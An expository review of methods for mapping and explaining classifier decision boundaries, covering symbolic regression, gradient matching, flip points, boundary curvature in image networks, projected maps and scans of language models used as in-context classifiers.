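The program can only combine the operations the user allows, so it could have found the first step of Casper's rule only if the user had included whole-number parts and remainders. The search can fail even on simple algebra. When *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification* used the program to classify polynomials by their roots, its performance fell sharply beyond the second degree, although neural networks reached 97.5 per cent on fourth-degree polynomials.

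### Fitting the score or the boundary

A formula can match a model's score everywhere or match only the boundary where the label changes. Suppose the product model turned its score into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−20(x1 × x2 − 0.25))). A formula for this probability needs about twelve parts, while x1 × x2 − 0.25 needs five, and its sign gives the same labels.

In *Exploring Hidden Semantics in Neural Networks with Symbolic Regression*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2022) drew random inputs, kept the 1,000 that seemed closest to the network's boundary, and fitted formulas to the network's values at those points. The formulas scored 100 per cent on test inputs for four of five datasets, but only about 76 per cent on the fifth, a mushroom dataset with 22 features. Luo and colleagues attribute the lower score to the sparseness of 1,000 points in so many dimensions.

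Their method needs class probabilities because it judges how close an input is to the boundary by how nearly equal they are. This is a poor guide when there are more than two classes. For example, the method rates an input with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 as closer to the boundary than one where two classes tie at 0.5, although only the second is on the boundary.

### Matching gradients

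Wetzel uses the score's gradient, the list of rates at which the score changes with each feature, instead of fitting the score's values or the labels. The method treats every invertible transformation of a quantity as equivalent to the quantity itself, so the search can ignore whichever transformation φ the network has applied. If the score is f(x) = φ(g(x)), then by the chain rule its gradient is the gradient of g multiplied by the single number φ′(g(x)). This changes the gradient's length but not the line along which it points.

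For the product x1 × x2, the gradient is (x2, x1). For log x1 + log x2 it is (1/x1, 1/x2), which is (x2, x1) divided by x1 × x2. After scaling to length 1, the two are identical. The method has four steps:

1. Train a network to separate two classes, then remove the final function that turns its score into a probability.
2. Keep the inputs to which the full network gives a probability between 0.0001 and 0.9999.
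3. Compute the gradient of the score at each of these inputs and scale it to length 1.
4. Use PySR to search for a formula whose own scaled gradients match.

Wetzel tested this on networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, each trained on data from a known rule. The first six rules gave these results:

| Label 1 if | Formula found |
|---|---|
| x1² + 2x2² > 1 | x1² + 2x2² |
| x1² + 3x1x2 + 2x2² > 5 | −0.712x1 + x2 |
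| x1² + sin(x2 + x3) > 1 | x1² + sin(x2 + x3) |
| exp(x1 − x2) − πx3 > 1 | exp(x1 − x2) − 3.125x3, after a transformation |
| x1 exp(−0.5(x2² + x3²)) > 0.2 | x1 exp(−0.479(x2² + x3²)) |
| x1x2 / ((x3 − x4)² + (x5 − x6)²) > 1 | x1x2 − ((x3 − x4)² + (x5 − x6)²) |

Without a network, a direct search for formulas that reproduced the training labels found only the first, third and fourth rules, but it recovered their thresholds. Gradient matching cannot recover a threshold because adding a constant to a formula does not change its gradient, so a tester has to find the threshold another way, such as by evaluating the formula at a flip point.

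Wetzel squares and rescales the second formula to get x1² + 2.81x1x2 + 1.97x2², and calls this a very good approximation. (Squaring the formula as printed gives a middle coefficient of −2.81, so one of the signs is probably a misprint.) Apart from rounding, this expression is a perfect square, so its boundary is a pair of parallel lines, while the rule's boundary is a hyperbola. One of the lines stays within about 0.04 of the hyperbola for x2 between 0 and 2, but at x2 = −3 the line is at x1 = 6.45 and the hyperbola is at 7.19.

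The sixth result gives the true boundary when the formula is set to zero, although Wetzel describes it as a failure to learn the division. This is because a ratio of positive numbers exceeds 1 exactly when the numerator exceeds the denominator. The ratio and the difference disagree only away from the boundary. The network learned from labels alone, so its score did not have to follow the ratio there, and the difference may even describe the network better.

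In a seventh test, examples had label 1 if x1x2 and x3x4 were both above 1, and label 0 if both were below 1. The data contained no mixed cases. A search for a formula that fit the labels found x1x2, which was enough to separate the classes. Gradient matching found x1x2 + x3x4, which the network's score followed closely. Wetzel concludes that reproducing a network's labels is different from interpreting the network.

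A hard-label scan doesn't supply these gradients directly. It can estimate their directions at points on the boundary, where they are normal to it, but estimating each normal requires a search along every feature. With six features and 20 queries per search, 1,000 normals would take about 120,000 queries. These normals still couldn't distinguish the ratio from the difference in the sixth test, because both formulas have the same normals along the boundary. *Discovering quantum phenomena with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026), which applies gradient matching to a quantum-physics model, trains a small auxiliary network to get the gradients. A tester with hard labels could try something similar, but any error in the auxiliary network would carry over into the formula.

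### Phases of matter

Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues (2026) directly compared score fitting with boundary fitting in *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter*. They studied quantum simulators, grids of atoms that physicists control with lasers to imitate magnetic materials. Each measurement is a snapshot in which every atom points up or down. The network had to tell whether a snapshot came from before or after a change in the material's behaviour.

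Each of TetrisCNN's parallel branches responds to a small pattern, such as one atom or two neighbours, and averages its response over the grid. A penalty during training suppresses branches that the task doesn't need. Because the atoms have only two states, each branch's output is a weighted sum of quantities physicists already use, such as the average product of neighbouring spins. A small ordinary network then turns the remaining outputs into a label.

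For the first simulator, an 8 × 8 grid that follows the Ising model, only the single-atom branch remained. The decision boundary was a threshold of 0.387 on the average spin, which runs from −1 to 1. From this, the researchers concluded that the network was detecting the atoms' departure from their initial, nearly uniform state, rather than the chequerboard order that appears later.

The second simulator follows the XY model, and its classifier kept three branches, so its boundary was a curved surface. The researchers fitted a quadratic equation to the network's labels, and it matched 99.84 per cent of the labels on held-out snapshots. When they rewrote the boundary in terms of the main physical quantity behind each branch, a flat surface matched 96.85 per cent and a quadratic one 98.30 per cent. The quadratic surface improved on the flat one mostly near the transition, where the flat one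 had disagreed with the network on about 3 per cent of snapshots.

To compare the two kinds of fit, they returned to the Ising classifier and used PySR to find formulas for its full score. Several formulas gave almost the same labels on familiar snapshots, although their R² for the score ranged from 0.50 to 1.00, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then made three families of unfamiliar inputs by taking a paramagnetic, a ferromagnetic and an antiferromagnetic arrangement and flipping four atoms at random. The boundary fit reproduced every label. The score formulas did well on two families, but their R² on the ferromagnetic one was only 0.56 to 0.85.

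Cybiński and colleagues note that a formula fitted to the boundary does not have to match how the score varies away from the threshold. They suggest that matching the whole score may favour complicated formulas that generalise less well, or that the result may depend on the operations PySR was allowed to use.

The comparison is limited because the researchers graded the boundary fit on labels and the formulas on scores, and they don't report whether the formulas also got the labels right. The label test was also easy. Flipping four atoms in a fully aligned grid of 64 leaves an average spin of 0.875 in either direction, and flipping four in a perfect chequerboard leaves it within 0.125 of zero. Both averages are far from 0.387, so even a badly placed threshold could have passed. The XY boundary would have been a harder test, but the researchers did not test it on unfamiliar inputs.

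There is stronger evidence that formulas for a network's full output extrapolate badly. In another experiment, the network estimated magnetic field strength, so there was no boundary to fit. PySR's formulas reached an R² of up to 0.92 on familiar snapshots, but all had an R² below −5 on the paramagnetic family.

### A threshold on the determinant

*Explaining Deep Network Classification of Matrices* (Farina and Korotov, 2025) applies symbolic regression to a problem in pure mathematics. A square matrix is monotone if it has an inverse with no negative entries, and mathematicians know no simple way to recognise all such matrices from their entries. Farina and Korotov generated 36,000 matrices of size 7 × 7, half of them monotone, with entries drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They gave their network the 49 entries and 24 quantities derived from them. It classified 99.0 per cent of the matrices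 correctly, but this figure includes the matrices it was trained on.

They gave PySR the network's labels for 1,000 matrices, coded as +1 for monotone and −1 for the rest. The preferred formula was

0.9720 + 0.0331/(1.5541 − |D|),

where D is the determinant. Farina and Korotov classify a matrix as monotone when this is positive, and say that this amounts to |D| being below about 1.59. The formula as printed doesn't support that reading. It is positive below 1.554, negative up to 1.588 and positive again for every larger value, so it labels nearly all matrices monotone.

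They give no figure for how often the formula agrees with the network. They also trained a decision tree, a sequence of yes/no questions, to imitate the network. The tree never labels a matrix monotone if |D| exceeds 0.93. The formula and the tree therefore give different labels to matrices with determinants between 0.93 and 1.55.

The better-supported finding is that the network relied mainly on two quantities, |D| and the absolute value of another coefficient of the matrix's characteristic polynomial. Every split in the tree used one of them, and a new network given only these two numbers was right 95.1 per cent of the time. But the two quantities can't define monotonicity. Reversing the sign of every entry in a monotone matrix also reverses the signs in its inverse, so the new matrix isn't monotone. Both quantities stay the same, so any rule based only on them must get one of the two matrices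 wrong.

The rule succeeds because of how Farina and Korotov built the dataset. Monotone matrices are extremely rare among random matrices but make up half of the sample. Their sign-reversed versions are just as rare among random matrices, and hardly any appear in the sample. The two-feature network wrongly accepted 7.2 per cent of the non-monotone matrices. Even if one random matrix in 1,000 were monotone, which is far more than the actual share, nearly 99 per cent of the random matrices it accepted would not be monotone. The determinant also depends on scale. Doubling every entry of a 7 × 7 matrix multiplies its determinant by 128 but doesn't change whether the matrix is monotone. Farina and Korotov acknowledge that matrices from real applications are rarely uniform and that their results may not carry over.

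### Copying a model from distances

A second model can imitate a boundary that no short formula describes. In *Smoothing the Black-Box*, Jiménez and Pujol (2026) consider an organisation that wants to replace an old classifier but has neither its training data nor its weights. The usual approach is to query the classifier at many artificial inputs and train a copy on the hard labels it returns. Jiménez and Pujol instead train the copy to predict each input's signed distance from the boundary, which is positive for one label and negative for the other. Inputs just on either side of the boundary then have similar targets, whereas hard labels jump from −1 to +1.

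They estimate the distances from hard labels in two ways. The first scatters m points in a ball around an input, moves to the nearest one with a different label, and repeats the search in a smaller ball around that point. For n inputs and up to r rounds, it takes up to n(rm + 1) queries. With 1,000 inputs, 100 points and five rounds, that is 501,000 queries.

The second method shares queries between neighbouring inputs. It surrounds each of a set of centres with a small inner cloud of points and a larger outer cloud, labels every point, and measures the distance from each inner point to the nearest outer point with the other label. With 100 centres, and ten inner points and 100 outer points per centre, it measures the same number of distances with 11,000 queries. A measured distance can't be shorter than the true one, but it can be longer, since the nearest outer point with the other label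 may lie well beyond the boundary. If the outer cloud contains no point with the other label, the method records a fixed maximum distance.

Jiménez and Pujol copied random forests, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks trained on six datasets with between 2 and 60 features. They could also raise each distance to a power α. At α = 0 only the label remains, at α = 1 the copy learns the full distance, and values in between give a compromise. The table compares copies trained on a million points with copies trained on labels alone. Negative numbers mean fewer errors or disagreements.

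| Copy | Test errors, α = 1 | Disagreements with original, α = 1 | Test errors, best α | Disagreements with original, best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | −7.5% | +3.8% | −12.4% | −4.2% |
| Medium neural network | −7.0% | +7.7% | −15.1% | −1.6% |
| Large neural network | −16.6% | +6.0% | −19.9% | −4.1% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | +0.9% | +59.8% | −5.2% | +14.2% |

At α = 1, the neural copies became more accurate on the original task but matched the original classifier less closely. Learning distances smooths out small irregularities in the boundary, which helps if they came from overfitting. But those irregularities are part of how the original behaves, and a smooth copy may erase a real isolated region. With smaller training sets, copies trained on distances tended to do better on both measures. The gains reported at the best α are best-case figures, because that α was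 selected using the results.

The comparison probably also favours distances, because it matches the number of training points rather than the number of queries. The outer clouds serve only to measure distances, but a hard-label copy could have trained on those points too. Distances also become harder to learn as features are added. On sonar data with 60 features, medium-sized neural copies of a random forest disagreed with it on 10.2 per cent of random inputs after training on labels, and on 14.4 per cent after training on distances at α = 1.

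### Agreement inside and outside the scanned range

High fidelity on fresh inputs is good evidence that a formula or copy will predict the model's labels on similar inputs. It doesn't show which score the model computes, since many scores share one boundary, and it may not show how the model labels inputs in regions the test data doesn't cover. In Wetzel's seventh test, x1x2 > 1 and x1x2 + x3x4 > 2 both separate the training classes perfectly. If x1x2 is 1.5 and x3x4 is 0.2, the first formula gives label 1 and the second gives label 0. The data contained no such input, but a tester can query the model with one.

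Outside the scanned range, a formula may follow the labelling rule more closely than the model does. Luo and colleagues saw signs of this when they fitted formulas to networks that predict numbers. Beyond the training range, the formulas tended towards the functions that had generated the data while the networks drifted away from them, so the formulas no longer described the networks there. Luo and colleagues regard this difference as an advantage because it can reveal where a network has gone wrong.

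Some divergence between a ReLU network and a curved formula is unavoidable. The network's boundary has a finite number of flat pieces, so any part that continues indefinitely eventually becomes straight. Suppose a ReLU network has learned the product rule almost perfectly on the unit square, and its last piece continues in a straight line from (1, 0.25) with the curve's slope at that point. The line reaches x2 = 0 at x1 = 2, while the curve x1 × x2 = 0.25 never reaches x2 = 0. At (2.5, 0.05), the formula gives label 0 and the network gives label 1.

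## Measurements on trained image and tabular networks

Researchers study an image classifier's boundary by measuring how far it lies from real inputs, how sharply it curves, and how closely two networks' boundaries match. They can't compare the boundary with a formula, because nobody can write down the rule that separates, for example, photographs of ships from photographs of aeroplanes. Many of these studies use CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 features because each of their 1,024 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value.

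### Why a single pixel rarely flips the label

Sweeping one feature at a time can miss a decision boundary that is very close to an image. Suppose the boundary is flat, depends equally on all d features, and lies at Euclidean distance r from the image. The shortest route to the boundary changes every feature slightly. A sweep of one feature moves almost parallel to the boundary and reaches it only after a distance of r√d. With 3,072 features, √d is about 55. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the boundary is typically 0.1 away, so one feature would have to change by about 5.5. It can change by at most 1, so the sweep finds no flip.

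A sweep does better if the network relies heavily on a few pixels, but a tester can't know this in advance. Besides the computation required and the correlations between features, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) give two more reasons not to change features one at a time in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*. A network's output may be constant over vast areas and change rapidly elsewhere, so it is hard to choose how much to change a feature. The features may also have incompatible scales.

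Researchers therefore change many features together. They look for the direction in which the boundary is closest, pick random directions, or examine a slice of the input space that passes through several real images.

### The closest flip point

The term "flip point" comes from Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's paper, which is mainly about the flip point closest to a given input. For an input x and a two-class network whose outputs add up to 1, the closest flip point x̂ solves this problem:

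minimise ‖x̂ − x‖ subject to z₁(x̂) = ½,

where z₁ is the output for the first class. With more classes, the outputs for the two classes of interest must be equal and every other output must be lower. Further constraints can keep pixel values within their range or force yes/no features to be 0 or 1.

In the product model, the closest flip point to (0.6, 0.3) is about (0.65, 0.385), which is 0.098 away. A single-feature sweep finds a flip almost as close, 0.117 away. From (0.2, 0.2), neither sweep finds a flip, but the closest flip point is (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.424 away. If the boundary is flat and features can take any value, the nearest single-feature flip is at most √d times as far away as the closest flip point, where d is the number of features. This limit is 1.4 times with two features and 55 times with 3,072.

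Finding the closest point on the decision boundary normally requires the network's scores. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's search took less than a second per image on a laptop, but it isn't guaranteed to find the closest point, because it can stop at a point that is closer only than the boundary points around it.

Two networks trained on MNIST digits took as input 100 numbers summarising each image's patterns of light and dark. One network classified an image of an 8 as a 3 with a score of 98 per cent. The closest flip point between 3 and 8 was 0.16 away, while those for the other digits were between 0.56 and 2.16 away. The short distance was therefore a sign of both the mistake and the right answer, despite the high score. More than 73 per cent of the networks' mistakes had scores of at least 80 per cent, but nearly all were close to a flip point.

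On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, the average distance to the closest flip point was 0.022 for misclassified test cases and 0.103 for correctly classified ones. The network classified 94.7 per cent of about 114 test cases correctly, so the 0.022 average comes from only about six mistakes.

Inputs near the boundary also had more influence on training. A new network trained on the 9,463 digits within 0.75 of a flip point reached 97.9 per cent accuracy. Training on the same number of randomly chosen digits gave 96.2 per cent, and training on the digits farthest from their flip points gave 90.6 per cent.

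The direction to the closest flip point shows which features change together. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary trained another network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For one person whom the data list as earning more, the closest flip point differed in six features:

| Feature | Person | Closest flip point |
|---|---|---|
| Capital gain | 0 | 625 |
| Capital loss | 1,902 | 1,862 |
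| Hours worked per week | 60 | 59.8 |
| Race | White | Asian or Pacific Islander |
| Type of employer | Private | State government |
| Marital status | Married to a civilian | Married to a member of the armed forces |

Which boundary point is closest depends on how the features are scaled. Here, numerical features ran from 0 to 100, and changing a category switched one yes/no feature off and another on, a distance of √2 (about 1.41). A change of race therefore counted as no larger than a change of about $2,800 in capital gain. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary call their scaling illustrative and say that specialists should choose the distance measure.

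The six changes together cover a distance of about 2.5. If this is the closest flip point, changing only the person's race could not flip the label, because that moves the input only 1.41. A sweep through the categories of race would find no flip, even though race is part of the smallest combination of changes that reaches the boundary.

### Shortcuts to the closest flip

A method that needs less computation estimates the distance to the boundary from the gradient of the score at the input, assuming the score keeps changing at the same rate. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, tested this on a network that separates CIFAR-10 ships from planes. The estimate was about half the true distance for images within 0.01 of the boundary. For some images farther away, it was too short by a factor of 20 or more.

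The gradient was more useful as a search direction. Following it until the label flipped led to a flip that was, on average, 1.06 times as far away as the closest one found. For 7 per cent of images, the search left the range of valid images before it reached a boundary. A tester can run this search by bisection with hard labels alone, but choosing the direction requires scores or weights.

Other boundary searches bisect the straight line between two images. Most such lines between images of different classes crossed the boundary once, though some crossed it several times. Among correctly classified ships in the test set, 89 per cent of the lines between pairs stayed within the ship region. Every pair could be joined by a path of lines within that region, so all these ships lie in one connected region.

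A region can be connected and still have a hole through it, like a ring. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) looked for such holes by drawing closed loops inside a region and trying to fill each one with a surface that kept the same label. This succeeded for all 2,000 loops in trained networks but for only 877 of 1,520 in networks with random weights. The search ran out of budget on the rest, so it may still be possible to fill them. The successes don't rule out islands of another label enclosed within the region, because with three or more features a surface can fill a loop by passing around an island.

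### Distances in 50 directions

The closest flip point describes the boundary in only one direction. Paiton and colleagues measured the distance to the boundary in many directions. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and tested ordinarily and adversarially trained versions of two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16. In adversarial training, the network also learns from images altered slightly to make it give the wrong label.

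For each image, they searched for the shortest change that flipped the label and used its direction as the first axis. They then found the shortest such change at right angles to the first, and continued until they had 50 axes. These axes define a 50-dimensional subspace of the 3,072-dimensional input space, centred on the image. They drew 100 random directions within subspaces of increasing size and found the boundary along each direction by bisection.

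Their accuracy figures show how many of the 100 images had a boundary within a given distance along the first and tenth axes:

| Distance | Ordinary training, first axis | Ordinary training, tenth axis | Adversarial training, first axis | Adversarial training, tenth axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
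| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

To produce these results, the boundary must curve around the image, or the image must have several boundaries nearby. If there were only a single flat boundary, moving at right angles to the shortest path to it would never reach it.

As the number of axes grew, the distance to the boundary grew smoothly but less than proportionally, and most of the increase came in the first few dimensions. Paiton and colleagues conclude that images have nearby boundaries throughout a large, continuous subspace. This counts against older suggestions that the small changes that fool a network are isolated points or come from sharp spikes in the boundary.

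The researchers divided the longest distance to the boundary along any sampled direction by the longest distance along an axis. A ratio of 2 means that the boundary was twice as far away somewhere between the axes as it was along the axis where it was farthest. The boundary usually changed smoothly from one axis to the next, but in some cases it was much farther away in between. The ratios were consistently smaller after adversarial training.

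The measurements may understate how far the boundary recedes, because Paiton and colleagues left out searches that met the boundary beyond the valid pixel range, and longer searches are more likely to leave that range. They excluded up to about 40 per cent of directions for the adversarially trained network and more for the ordinarily trained one. The problem was worse for MNIST, whose pixels are mostly close to black or white. With six axes, 90 per cent of searches on the ordinarily trained network met the boundary outside the range.

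### How training changes curvature

A flat surface has zero curvature, and a sphere of radius r has a curvature of 1/r in every direction. A network's boundary can bend by different amounts in different directions, so Paiton and colleagues calculated the curvature in each direction separately. They used networks with smooth units because the boundary of a ReLU network is flat except at its bends.

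They first checked their formula on spheres, whose curvature is known. For a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 10, the curvature should be 0.1. Their formula was correct to within rounding error, while one earlier formula was off by an average of 0.01 and another by about 150,000.

They then measured the boundary around 50 of the images. At every boundary point it bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. It was more curved near the small changes that fool the network than between two ordinary test images, and more curved within the subspaces they had found by optimisation than within random ones. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter in both kinds of place, though the difference was smaller in random subspaces. A flatter boundary makes it easier to estimate boundary normals from sweeps.

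Training method affected distance and curvature much more than architecture did. The two ordinarily trained networks were nearly indistinguishable on these measures. Among the adversarially trained networks, the WideResNet's boundary was farther away. The curvature comparison between architectures is less certain, because the larger network required so much computation that its curvature was measured on only ten images and eight axes.

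Adversarial training also increased the variety of neighbouring classes for eight of the ten categories in the ResNet-50 and six in the WideResNet. In the ResNet-50, however, the neighbours were less often classes that people would consider similar.

A map built only from flips along the axes would therefore often roughly show the boundary between them, but it would miss the places where the boundary recedes. The axes in this study were also unusually favourable, because Paiton and colleagues used optimisation to choose ones along which the boundary is close, and each axis can change thousands of pixel values at once. Their results don't suggest that a tester could map the boundary by changing one pixel at a time, since most of those sweeps would probably find no flip. Even the 50 optimised axes cover less than 2 per cent of the image's dimensions.

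### Slices through chosen images

A slice shows the boundary between axes directly, but a randomly placed slice usually shows very little. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) cut slices through images of random pixels and found large, smooth regions. One network labelled all of these images "bird". Networks seem to have detailed boundaries only near the kinds of images they were trained on.

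Somepalli and colleagues also prove that a network whose score changes slowly enough must give almost the same score to nearly all images of random pixels. The pictures are better evidence about real networks than this theorem is, because a confident score in an ordinarily trained network can fall to one half within a distance of 0.1, which is too fast for the theorem to guarantee anything useful.

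Each slice is the plane through three real images. The network labels a grid of points on this plane, covering the space between the images and a small margin around them. Distances in the resulting picture are proportional to distances in the input space. Exact methods can draw such slices from the network's weights, but querying a grid of points works for any network.

### Projected decision maps

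A slice through three images leaves out the rest of the dataset. A projected decision map tries to put all the data on one picture. Wang and Telea (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, describe the usual steps:

1. Place every data point on a flat page so that similar points stay close together. This is the projection.
2. Fit a second function, the inverse projection, that turns any position on the page back into a full set of features.
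3. Lay a fine grid of pixels over the page and convert each pixel into an input.
4. Query the classifier with each input and colour the pixel according to the label.

The inverse projection sends the flat map to a curved sheet in the input space, and the classifier labels only points on that sheet. The map therefore doesn't cover the whole input space, although it looks as if it does. Its lines show where the sheet crosses the classifier's decision boundary.

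Wang and Telea demonstrated this on flower measurements with only three features, so that they could draw the sheet and the real boundary together. One of their classifiers, a decision tree, gave the same label to two separate blocks of the space. Only one of the three mapping methods they tested showed two blocks, so a reader of either of the other maps would have missed the gap.

They then estimated how many dimensions the data occupied locally, before and after projecting it to two dimensions and mapping it back. For MNIST, the estimate fell from about 53 to between 2 and 6, depending on the method. A finer grid did not help, because it only added more points on the same surface.

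Distances on the map can also mislead. *Exploring Classifiers with Differentiable Decision Boundary Maps* (Machado, Behrisch and Telea, 2024) estimated each pixel's distance to the boundary in the full input space of an MNIST classifier. Some areas that looked well inside a region on the map were close to a boundary in a direction the map didn't show. Adding ten mislabelled points from one such area to 5,000 training examples and retraining the classifier visibly changed its map.

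*LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) lets the user pull the sheet towards chosen data points, so that it sweeps through more of the space. The user gets many maps instead of one, but each still shows only a surface. A flat slice is better for measuring distances or curvature, while a projected map is more useful for finding groups of data to examine more closely.

### Training the same network twice

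Before training, a network's weights are random, and two copies that start from different weights may draw different boundaries. Somepalli and colleagues tested how different they are. They trained each architecture several times on CIFAR-10, drew slices through 500 random sets of three images, and compared the labels at 2,500 points on each slice. The agreement figures below are the share of points that received the same label from two copies:

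| Architecture | Test accuracy | Agreement between copies |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.3% | 83.7% |
| VGG | 93.1% | 80.9% |
| Vision transformer | 75.5% | 75.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.0% | 66.5% |

Somepalli and colleagues describe the boundaries as strongly similar across training runs, and their pictures support this. But two ResNet-18 copies that are each right on 95.3 per cent of test images must agree on at least 90.6 per cent of them, and they agree on only 83.7 per cent of points on the slices. The copies therefore disagree more between images, where a boundary scan makes most of its queries, than on the images themselves.

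Agreement between ResNet-18 copies also varied with the training algorithm, from 79.8 to 87.2 per cent. ResNet-18, VGG and other convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, had similar boundaries. The boundaries of vision transformers, MLP-Mixers and fully connected networks differed from these and from each other. A network trained to copy another's outputs usually had a boundary closer to the original's than one trained in the normal way.

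Wider networks tended to reproduce their boundaries better, but reproducibility did not rise steadily with width. Somepalli and colleagues gave 20 per cent of the training images wrong labels and trained versions of ResNet-18 with different numbers of filters. Very narrow and very wide versions had smooth boundaries that changed little between runs. At widths in between, at about the size where the network could just fit most of the training labels, the regions broke into many small pieces that changed from run to run.

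Most of these pieces disappeared in wider networks, even though those networks also fitted the wrong labels. Bisection in random directions showed that the regions around the mislabelled images grew, so the pieces were not simply islands around those images. An island in a map of a medium-sized network may therefore reflect the random starting weights rather than anything in the data.

Later studies have tested related questions but have not repeated the slice comparison. Paiton and colleagues trained MNIST networks from five starting points and found that the distance to the boundary varied less between copies than between images. This doesn't show that the copies have the same boundary, because two boundaries can be equally far from an image in different directions. *FlowGenesis* (2026) compared networks that adjust their own structure during training. Separately trained copies gave the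 same label to about 84 per cent of news articles but only 55 to 57 per cent of CIFAR-10 images. The networks were also less accurate on the images, which by itself lowers agreement.

*Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) illustrates how two networks can have the same test accuracy but different boundaries, so a map of one can't be used as a map of the other. Someone with the training data can train several copies and scan each one. The parts of the boundary that appear in every copy are more likely to come from the data than from chance.

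## Scans of language models

Image and tabular classifiers take a fixed list of numbers as input, but a large language model takes text and produces more text. To scan a language model, a tester first has to turn it into a classifier. The tester writes a prompt with gaps for the feature values and tells the model to answer with one of two words, which serve as the labels. The tester then fills the gaps with numbers and varies one of them while keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

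### What has to stay fixed

In a scan of a language model, the classifier is the model together with its prompt, so the boundary can change even when the weights don't. Many prompts contain labelled examples, and the model labels a new input by following the pattern in them, which researchers call in-context learning. Replacing one example can move the boundary, much as retraining moves the boundary of an ordinary classifier. The tester therefore has to keep constant the examples, their order, the wording of the question, the names of the labels and any hidden instructions the provider adds.

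The sampling temperature also has to stay fixed. A language model computes a score for every possible next token, and the temperature controls how random the choice is. At 0, the model always returns the token with the highest score. At 1, it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so if "Foo" has a probability of 55 per cent and "Bar" 45 per cent, nearly half of the queries return "Bar". With one-token labels, changing the temperature doesn't move the boundary, because it divides both scores by the same number and the higher one stays higher. But if the model writes out its reasoning before the label, the temperature can move the point where the two labels are equally common, because it affects that reasoning.

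### Fragmented maps

Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) published an early set of maps in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. Their main tasks had two features and two classes, and the examples formed either two clusters, one ring inside another, or two interlocking half-moons. Each prompt listed pairs of numbers with labels such as "Foo" and "Bar" and ended with an unlabelled pair. They laid a 50 by 50 grid over the range of the examples and sent a separate prompt for every point, so each map took 2,500 queries.

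With 128 examples in the prompt, all six models in the comparison produced fragmented maps, even when a straight line could separate the two classes. Standard methods such as support vector machines produced smooth regions on the same kind of task. Size made no clear difference to the fragmentation among models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, and OpenAI's much more capable GPT-4o also produced a fragmented map. Increasing the number of examples from 8 to 256 tended to raise accuracy but left the regions fragmented. The test accuracy of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B rose with more examples about as fast as that of the standard methods, so it did not reveal the fragmentation.

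For the open models, Zhao and colleagues compared the scores of the two label tokens directly, so random sampling can't explain the islands. For GPT-4o they used the generated token, which may add some noise. They judged smoothness by eye and gave no measure of fragmentation. Even so, on maps like these, a sweep from a slightly different base point could find a different flip.

Several changes that should not matter also moved the boundary. Llama 3 8B produced a different map for each of five orderings of the same 32 examples. Swapping the class names "Foo" and "Bar" should only rename the regions, but it flipped predictions, so the words influenced the answer. Storing the weights of Llama 2 7B with 4 bits instead of 8 changed the label mainly where the two classes had been almost equally likely, including areas around some of the examples.

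Further training on 1,000 other classification tasks smoothed a model's maps, provided that it changed the earlier layers and not just the last one. Further training on the examples from the prompt did not smooth them. A version of Llama 3 8B trained only on tasks with a straight boundary also produced smoother maps for rings, half-moons, and tasks with three or four classes.

Better prompt examples helped without any training. Zhao and colleagues found the grid points where the model was least certain, labelled them with a reliable classifier, and added them to the prompt. This gave smoother maps than adding the same number of random examples. In effect, they used a boundary scan to choose the examples. However, all of these remedies produce a new classifier, so they don't help a tester who has to describe the existing system.

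### Newer models

The closest repeat on newer models is Garnelo and Czarnecki's *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026). They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 two-feature tasks, including spirals and chequerboards, with 60 labelled examples each. For each task, the model labelled a 20 by 20 grid of points, 100 per prompt. They repeated this ten times with the points in a different order and kept the majority label for each point.

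These maps looked much more like those of an ordinary classifier. On average, 91.6 per cent of the labels matched those of a Gaussian process, a statistical method that tends to give nearby points the same label. Copying the label of the nearest example matched 91.0 per cent. Most disagreements lay near the boundaries. Garnelo and Czarnecki chose the Gaussian process as the best match out of 252 classifiers, which slightly inflates the 91.6 per cent figure. For a second model, Qwen3-235B, the closest matches were also distance-based methods.

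The improvement can't all be credited to the models, because the procedure also differed. A majority vote removes isolated errors, a coarser grid hides small islands, and a model that labels 100 points in one answer can make them consistent with each other. On other datasets, sending a quarter as many points per prompt hardly changed the accuracy, but Garnelo and Czarnecki did not try one point at a time, so it is unclear whether single queries would produce a smooth map.

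A clear decision map for two features also does not reliably show how a model will perform on tables with more columns. Garnelo and Czarnecki expanded their two-feature data to up to 64 columns, each a different mixture of the original two, which added no new information. Eight ordinary classifiers stayed as accurate or improved, but Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell quickly. On benchmark datasets with about 16 or more columns, Claude usually did no better than always guessing the most common class. None of the 252 classifiers matched more than 64.8 per cent of Claude's labels on those benchmarks. Rounding the inputs to one decimal place did not change accuracy, so the number of digits did not explain the poor results.

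Another risk is that a scan of a well-known dataset partly maps what the model remembers from its training. Garnelo and Czarnecki removed every example of one class from the prompt and asked the model to label the removed rows. A classifier that relied only on the examples could never return the missing label. Claude Opus 4.6 returned it almost every time on two well-known datasets, iris flowers and breast cancer, even though the columns had numbers instead of names.

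### Complete maps as an answer key

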